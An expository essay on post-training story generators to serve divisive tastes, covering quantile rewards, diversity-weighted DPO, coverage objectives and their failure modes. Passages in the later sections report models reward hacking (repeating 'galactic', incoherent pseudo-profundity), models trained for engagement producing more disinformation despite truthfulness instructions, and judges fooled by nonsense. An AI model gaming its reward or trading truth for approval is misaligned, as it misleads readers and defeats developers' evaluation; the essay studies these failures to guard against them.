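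The term "quantile" can be just as misleading. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces an output's reward with the share of the starting model's own outputs, for the same prompt, that score no higher. An output that beats or equals 90% of them gets 0.9, regardless of which people like it. The method uses ranks because the formula for the optimal trained model contains a constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1, and estimating that constant from samples can be impractical. With β = 0.1 and rewards that follow a bell curve, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. When the rewards are ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, the constant is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$.

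Tests of the method covered chat and programming problems from LeetCode. On the LeetCode problems, it reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, compared with 20.9% for the starting model and 30.2% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

Ranking outputs against each other can make matters worse for P. If the starting model writes only S and P, half the time each, S has a rank of 1 and P a rank of 0.5. This widens the gap between them from 0.12 to 0.5, and at β = 0.1 P's share of the output would fall to 0.7%. Variation between drafts would make this effect much smaller. Still, P is 6 points ahead of S at the 75th percentile of readers, but behind S when scored by its quantile among outputs.

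### Rewarding stories that differ from the rest

A developer who wants more variety can ask for it directly. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, did this by changing DPO so that a model learns more from unusual stories that readers liked. Their loss for a pair of stories is

$$-\delta_w \log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big),$$

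where $y_w$ is the preferred story and $y_l$ the other one. Without $\delta_w$, this is ordinary DPO. The weight $\delta_w$ is the preferred story's deviation, meaning its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. The team measured distance in meaning with one neural network and distance in style with another. They then rescaled the deviations so that the smallest for each prompt is 0 and the average is 1. For example, four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 could get weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3.

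Chung and colleagues trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 421,000 stories from r/WritingPrompts, the forum that Fein and colleagues used. They treated the story with more upvotes as the better one in each pair. They then had each model write four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored quality with a reward model that predicts upvotes. The best model's stories were about as varied as those of the forum's human writers, and scored only slightly below those of the best commercial chatbots of the time. Telling GPT-4o to make each story very different from its previous ones didn't produce nearly as much variety.

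Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They read summaries, and answered two questions about each pair of sets:

| Comparison | Which set has the best story? | Which set is more varied? |
|---|---|---|
| New method against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| New method against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The remaining answers were "hard to decide". The comparison with GPT-4o is clearer, but it mixes the effect of the weighting with that of training on forum stories. The comparison with DPO isolates the weighting, but the difference in quality could be due to chance. The difference in variety was statistically significant, but the evaluators' agreement on it was only 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

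Some of the variety may also come from stories that ignore the prompt. One prompt was a line of dialogue telling a trembling loved one that he is king now. All four of GPT-4o's stories were about someone daunted by a new position of power. Judging by their one-sentence summaries, the new model's stories included two that fit the prompt, about a president with a moral conflict and a young bear prince, but also one about a couple sheltering from a storm and one about a child who meets spirits while diving.

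Could this method help P? If the training data recorded individual readers' choices between P and S, P would overtake S as soon as its weight was 12% higher, because it loses so narrowly. With upvote totals, S simply wins the pair, and P's weight counts only in pairs that P wins against other stories. But if S closely resembles the other stories for its prompt, its own weight may be zero, and then its win over P has no effect on training. (Too many zeros can hurt. When Chung and colleagues kept at most four stories per prompt, quality fell until they set a minimum weight of 0.1.)

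So the method can protect a divisive story only if it is also unusual, and it gives the same protection to an unusual story that everyone likes.

### Counting each reader's favourite

Distance between stories is only a stand-in for what a varied set is good for, which is that different readers can each find something they like. A coverage objective measures that directly. For a set of stories $Y$, it takes each reader's utility for their favourite story in the set and averages it over readers:

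$$C(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\max_{y\in Y} u_i(y)\Big].$$

Best-of-k averages over readers first and then picks one story for everyone. Coverage lets each reader pick and averages afterwards, which can never give a lower result for the same set. The table includes Story R, which every reader values at +3:

| Stories offered | P's fans get | Other readers get | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
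| P | 6 | −2 | 1.2 |
| S and P | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R and S | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R and P | 6 | 3 | 4.2 |

Offering S and P together achieves the same 2.4 as a system that knows which readers are fans, because readers choose the story they prefer. P and R also conflict less in the last rows. R is the better choice if everyone must get the same story, but once R is in the set, adding P raises the average by 1.2, while adding S doesn't raise it.

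To train a generator this way, a developer could have it write a set of stories and reward each one by how much coverage would fall without it. In a set of one S and one P, P gets a reward of 2.4 and S gets 1.2. In a set of two P's, both get zero, because removing one leaves coverage unchanged. This discourages repetition without requiring a measure of how different the stories are. With sets of four and no KL penalty, the best generator writes P about 56% of the time and S the rest, for an average coverage of 2.19.

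Computing the objective requires knowing which readers like which stories. Story Q divides readers in the same proportions as P. If the two stories have the same fans, offering both gives an average of 1.2, no better than P alone. If no reader is a fan of both, the average is 4.4. The developer can't tell which case is true from separate distributions for P and Q, and would need a model of each reader on a representative panel.

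Readers also have to recognise their favourite before they have read everything. If they choose correctly between S and P with probability $c$, the average is $3.6c - 1.2$. Choosing at random gives 0.6, and the pair beats P alone only if readers choose correctly more than two thirds of the time. A short description of each story might be enough for that, but four unlabelled files probably wouldn't be. S also helps here only because it gives people who dislike P something else to read. If they could skip P and lose nothing, P alone would give 2.4.

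### Training to one definite taste

Another option is to train a model for a particular taste instead of trying to please everyone. Krea did this with FLUX.1 Krea, arguing that a model tuned to everyone's combined tastes satisfies nobody. According to LoraAI's *FLUX 1 Krea*, the team started from a raw model without the usual "AI aesthetics". They trained it on images hand-picked to meet their own standard, along with some generated by their earlier model Krea 1, and then used preference training.

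A story generator tuned this way to P's fans would write P every time. It would be a poor general-purpose model, because 60% of readers would dislike its output. It makes more sense as one of several models, since the average returns to 2.4 when readers can choose between it and a model that writes S.

There are few independent tests of the approach. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, FLUX.1 Krea followed requests for unattractive pictures more closely than the standard Flux model, which suggests that a definite taste needn't make a model rigid. Why Try AI's *Hands-on with Krea 1*, an informal comparison, found that some of that model's pictures could pass for amateur photographs but that it was worse at following prompts. On Hacker News, a user who asked FLUX.1 Krea for an octopus DJ kept getting human-like hands. Another user removed them by asking for no fingers, but this also removed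 every other human-like detail. None of these tests measured whether some viewers love the model's pictures and others hate them.

Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own service, though the weights can still be downloaded, according to Krea's *FLUX 3* page. Its newest model, Krea 3, came out in October 2026 and has its own technical report. Krea 3 edits existing images, and the announcement reposted in Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes* (2026) promotes its speed, price and consistency, so it can't be used to judge the value of a definite taste. In *A New Krea*, an earlier post announcing the company's funding, Perez and Rodriguez had promised a new generation of models that would learn each user's taste.

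Krea 2 is more relevant, because it generates pictures from text and its makers wanted a wide range of styles. At its launch in May 2026, Krea (2026) complained that most image models tend to return something "polished, safe, and nice". Yet Lee, Millon and colleagues report in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that they trained it partly on a "general aesthetic" reward, alongside rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding errors such as extra fingers. They trained the aesthetic reward on preference pairs, some of them synthetic. The company collected all the human judgments in-house, from people who knew the model well, so the reward is still a pooled score, but probably from a much narrower group than the public.

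The team also distrusts standard aesthetic filters, which may reject deliberate blur as a defect. They used quality scores to remove only extremely poor pictures from the initial training data. They say the finished model ranks in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for text-to-image models. That leaderboard pools people's votes, so a high rank is evidence of broad appeal.

The explicit reward for variety is in a separate part of the system, the prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description for the image model. Lee and colleagues found that an expander can settle into "a single safe, high-reward house style". To counter this, they generated several pictures per prompt and added a reward for how much the pictures differed, as measured by another neural network. When they tried to phase this reward out, the pictures quickly became less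 varied once its weight was too small, so they kept it throughout training. The report gives no figures for this.

A small calculation suggests why the change could be sudden. Suppose a generator writes P with probability $p$ and S otherwise, there is no KL penalty, and any two drafts of different kinds earn a bonus of $b$. Two random drafts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the total reward is

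$$-0.118\,p + 2b\,p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5 - 0.0295/b$. A bonus of 1 keeps P at 47% of the output and a bonus of 0.1 keeps it at 20.5%, but at 0.059 P disappears completely.

A diversity bonus is attractive for works like P because a modest one can keep P in the output and still exclude stories that everyone dislikes. By the same formula, the bonus needed to keep a story is half its deficit in pooled score. A story that every reader values at −2 has a deficit of 2, so it would need a bonus of more than 1, about 17 times what P needs. But the bonus that keeps P would also keep a story that every reader finds very slightly worse than S, if that story is as different from S as P is. Such a story has the same pooled score as P, even though it has no fans.

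## How does a reward for disagreement fail?

It is hard to write a story that 40% of readers love, and easy to write one that amuses a few people by offending everyone else. Several of the rewards that help Story P also help the second kind of story. Suppose the generator can write a provocation that 30% of readers value at +3 and 70% at −6:

| | Story S | Story P | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
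| Average | 0 | 1.2 | −3.3 |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry score | 0 | −0.12 | −0.91 |
| 75th percentile | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Average plus one standard deviation | 0 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| 10th percentile | 0 | −2 | −6 |

The provocation ranks last by the average and the pooled score, but above S by the 75th percentile and the average plus one standard deviation. If the generator starts out writing S and the provocation equally often, training on the 75th percentile at β = 1 raises the provocation to 95% of the output.

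Both rewards still rank P above the provocation, so after training the generator would write P more often if it had started out equally likely to write either. But if it starts out writing 100 provocations for every P, then at β = 1 it would still write about five for every P after training. A weaker KL penalty would favour P, provided the reward model scored both stories correctly.

### What a floor would reject

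The limit suggested earlier, a floor of −3 on a story's 10th percentile, removes the provocation and keeps S and P. The developer can apply this limit without knowing why readers hate a story.

That simplicity also leads to mistakes. If 89% of readers value a story at +6 and 11% at −4, its average utility is 4.9, but it fails the floor. A group smaller than a tenth of readers also can't make a story fail, however much they dislike it. A story that 9% of readers value at −50 and everyone else at 0 would pass, although its average is lower than the provocation's.

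Stravinsky's ballet *The Rite of Spring* would probably have failed such a test at its Paris premiere in May 1913, where part of the audience jeered and shouted so loudly that the dancers struggled to hear the orchestra. Less than a year later, another Paris audience heard the music in concert, and admirers carried Stravinsky out on their shoulders. Perhaps nobody had changed their mind, since the concert left out the dancing, which had caused much of the offence, and people knew what to expect. Even so, a floor based on the first audience's reaction would have kept the work from the second audience. One work that later became famous can't show how often a floor would make this mistake.

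### Shock and partisanship

Social platforms have already tried rewarding strong reactions of any kind. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that in 2017 Facebook's ranking began to count each angry reaction as five likes. "Love", "sad" and "wow" reactions had the same weight, according to Nieman Lab (2021). One employee warned that users might see more controversial posts and fewer agreeable ones. By 2019, the company's data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

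An audit of Twitter provides more careful evidence. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, based on predictions of what the user would share, reply to or linger on. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Compared with the recent tweets, the ranked ones differed as follows:

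| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the user's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Whether users wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, for political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected angrier political tweets that users wanted less. Engagement isn't the same as disagreement, and Twitter was choosing among existing tweets, not training a generator. But unlike a ranking, a generator can learn to write new provocations.

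Asking people what they want helps only partly. Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets shown to each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them, which reduced anger and partisanship. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. An upper-quantile reward has a similar weakness, because a story that mocks one group can get sincere top ratings from readers who enjoy the mockery.

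El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 12.5% more populist rhetoric. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The training rewarded approval rather than disagreement. But rewarding approval penalizes a model somewhat for repelling people, and a 75th-percentile reward removes most of that penalty.

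### Obscurity that some readers take for depth

Vague writing could also divide readers if some of them find it profound. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked 280 students to rate how profound they found ten sentences that a program had assembled from buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Students who found one sentence profound tended to find the others profound too (the ratings had a reliability of 0.82, where 1 is perfect consistency). Students who did better on tests of vocabulary and reflective thinking gave lower ratings. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from lasting differences between readers, so repeat ratings wouldn't remove it.

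Obscurity may not win devoted fans, however. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* reports how meaningful people found similar sentences, on a scale from 1 to 6. "The hidden meaning transforms the abstract beauty" averaged 2.62, with a standard deviation of 1.26. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, only about 7% of people gave it a 5 or 6, far too few to bring the 75th percentile up to 5.

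In art, obscurity seems to raise average ratings more than their spread. In *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019) showed 200 students computer-generated abstract pictures, half of them with randomly generated titles. The titles raised the average profundity rating from 2.31 to 2.60 out of 5, while the standard deviation of the students' average ratings rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. In a later experiment, mundane titles such as "Canvas 8" had no such effect.

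Even the effect on averages may be small outside the laboratory. *Maybe bullshit doesn't make the art grow profounder after all* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes a study in which 107 visitors to a Polish gallery read simplified, natural or deliberately obscure descriptions of paintings. The type of description explained less than 1% of the variance in their judgments of quality and price.

Obscurity is probably a bigger problem when a language model is the judge. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich. He asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the literary quality of increasingly far-fetched versions of a plain passage about a man walking in the rain. The models gave high ratings to near-nonsense, including the phrase "Photons whispering prayers". If a developer used such a judge to predict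 readers' enthusiasm, a generator could raise its reward by writing stories that no reader is enthusiastic about.

### Incoherence and long training

Some of these flaws appear even without a reward for disagreement. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to raise its score from the pooled reward model that Fein and colleagues had fitted to Reddit votes. The reward kept rising for 200 training steps, but the stories' score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

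The team then repeated the training, adding a second language model to look for flaws. Every five steps, this model read a sample of stories and their rewards, and could write a penalty for a flaw the reward model seemed to favour. From then on, any story with that flaw lost half a point of reward.

The first penalty, at step 10, was for dialogue that sounds deep but contradicts itself or goes in circles. The next was for garbled text, such as stray foreign characters mid-sentence. Later penalties covered stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, villains who change sides after a short speech, and endings that run through several epilogues. With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's preferences.

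The catalogue shows that training on stories can quickly produce pseudo-profundity and incoherence. It doesn't show that these flaws divide readers, because they came from a pooled reward. An upper-quantile reward might be even easier to exploit with such writing, because the reward model would only have to wrongly predict that a quarter of readers would love the result.

Some of the penalties could also apply to good fiction. One is for characters who deliver long philosophical lectures, which would count against parts of *The Brothers Karamazov*. Another is for official-looking documents in the middle of a story, and a judge who applied it loosely would penalize *Dracula*, which is made up of diaries, letters and newspaper cuttings.

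Longer training brings other problems. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tracks story generators over about 460 training steps, using a large model trained on Reddit votes to judge quality. The stories finished an average of 60 Elo points below their peak when the reward models gave a verdict straight away, and 130 points below when the reward models reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, the judge would prefer the best version to the last one about 59% and 68% of the time, respectively. Some of this drop arises because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, and no people rated the stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best point in training had the same opening line.

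In the study, one reward model agreed with the judge on 79% of existing story pairs and a later version agreed on 82%, but the earlier version trained the better generator. A distributional reward model may therefore accurately predict the spread of opinion on existing stories in tests before use and still be a poor guide once a generator starts training against it.

### Manufactured disagreement

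People can also create a wide spread of ratings on purpose. When the video game *The Last of Us Part II* came out in June 2020, users flooded the review site Metacritic with scores of 0 and 1. Many objected to its female leads and gay characters. Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, analysed 51,120 reviews in English and found that about 70% of the scores were 0, 1 or 10. The low scores came first, followed by a wave of 10s. Some people who gave a 10 wrote that the game didn't deserve it, but that they wanted to cancel out the low scores.

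A developer who looked only at the spread of scores might take the game for a cult work, although some of those scores were tactical. Removing fake accounts wouldn't have solved the problem, because most of the reviewers seem to have been real people. Cantone and colleagues found only 1,722 suspicious reviews, though Metacritic may already have deleted others. 79% of the reviewers had never reviewed anything else on the site. Metacritic now waits at least 48 hours before it accepts user reviews, according to *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024). That makes it harder to attack a game on release day, but a group can still do so once the delay ends.

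Quantiles are a clear target for organised groups. Suppose 100 honest readers all value a story at 0. If 34 other accounts give it top marks, they set its 75th percentile. If 12 accounts instead claim to hate it, they push its 10th percentile below the floor. A floor on the 10th percentile therefore lets any group that supplies just over a tenth of the ratings veto a story. The risk is greatest for developers who train on public votes and much lower for those who choose their raters at random.

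### The conflict with safety

Safety researchers have used disagreement as a warning sign. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the 1st-percentile score and found that it roughly halved how often a reward model preferred a harmful chatbot answer to a safe one.

This worked because the training data mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harm. An answer that helped with something dangerous looked good when judged for helpfulness and terrible when judged for harm, so the model predicted a wide spread, with the harm judgments reflected at the bottom.

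An upper quantile would reflect the judgments about helpfulness instead, so the score would no longer account for the danger. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't test this, but they trained a standard reward model on the helpfulness judgments alone. It scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard model trained on both kinds of judgment.

The same conflict can arise in fiction. Someone might ask for a story in which a character explains how to do something dangerous. Readers who want the instructions would love an accurate answer, and scoring by an upper quantile would reflect their enthusiasm but not everyone else's alarm. Scoring by a very low quantile would reject the story, but it would also reject P, whose critics are only bored or annoyed. A predicted distribution doesn't show why people disagree, so no choice of quantile can separate dangerous stories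 from merely divisive ones.

### Which safeguards help?

The best protection against harmful stories is to judge harm separately. A reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained only on harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher just 3.7% of the time. It was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, but that doesn't matter if the developer uses it only to reject unsafe stories, however popular, and then ranks the rest by enthusiasm. This requires separate judgments of harm, though, and if raters treat every bleak or violent scene as harmful, the filter will reject much distinctive fiction.

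A provocation may be insulting without being dangerous, so a floor is still useful. However, noise makes a floor much harder to apply than it appears in the opening table. Suppose 20 readers rate P, the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1, and the developer uses the second-lowest rating as the 10th percentile. P would fail the floor about 58% of the time, because a couple of its critics would probably rate it below −3 by chance. If each reader rated P twice and the developer averaged the results, P would fail about 24% of the time. With four ratings each, it would fail about 3% of the time. The two lower figures assume that the noise is independent each time a reader rates P, which is doubtful if readers remember their earlier ratings.

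Having the same people rate a story twice doesn't help against provocation, because its fans and critics would both give the same ratings again. It might be more useful to collect ratings before and after reading. Cantone and colleagues propose that review sites let people rate a game before its release and again afterwards, and keep both ratings. A developer could similarly ask readers to rate a one-line description of a story, then the story itself. If readers love or hate the description and their ratings don't change after reading, they may be reacting to the subject rather than the writing.

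To discourage partisan stories, a developer could require enthusiasm from more than one group. Suppose half the readers belong to Group A and half to Group B, and the reward is the lower of the two groups' 75th percentiles:

| Story and its fans | Group A | Group B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, fans in both groups equally | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P, all fans in Group A | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| Provocation, all fans in Group A | 3 | −6 | −6 |
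| Provocation, fans in both groups equally | 3 | 3 | 3 |

This rule rejects the provocation if all its fans belong to one group, but it rejects P under the same condition. The choice of groups is therefore crucial. Grouping readers by political allegiance would penalise stories that flatter one party, but grouping them by literary taste would penalise the stories the developer wanted to protect. The rule also doesn't penalise crude humour that amuses 30% of both groups, so the developer would still need the floor.

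Milli and colleagues tried a milder approach. They again ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, but broke ties in favor of tweets that didn't express political hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. A developer could break ties the same way between story drafts with similar predicted enthusiasm.

No fixed set of rules is likely to catch every exploit. In a separate experiment on counselling, Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that targeted the flaws they had found. The next generator they trained still exploited the reward model, mostly in new ways. A developer who rewards enthusiasm should therefore show new stories to new readers throughout training, and stop training when the predicted number of fans rises but the real number doesn't.
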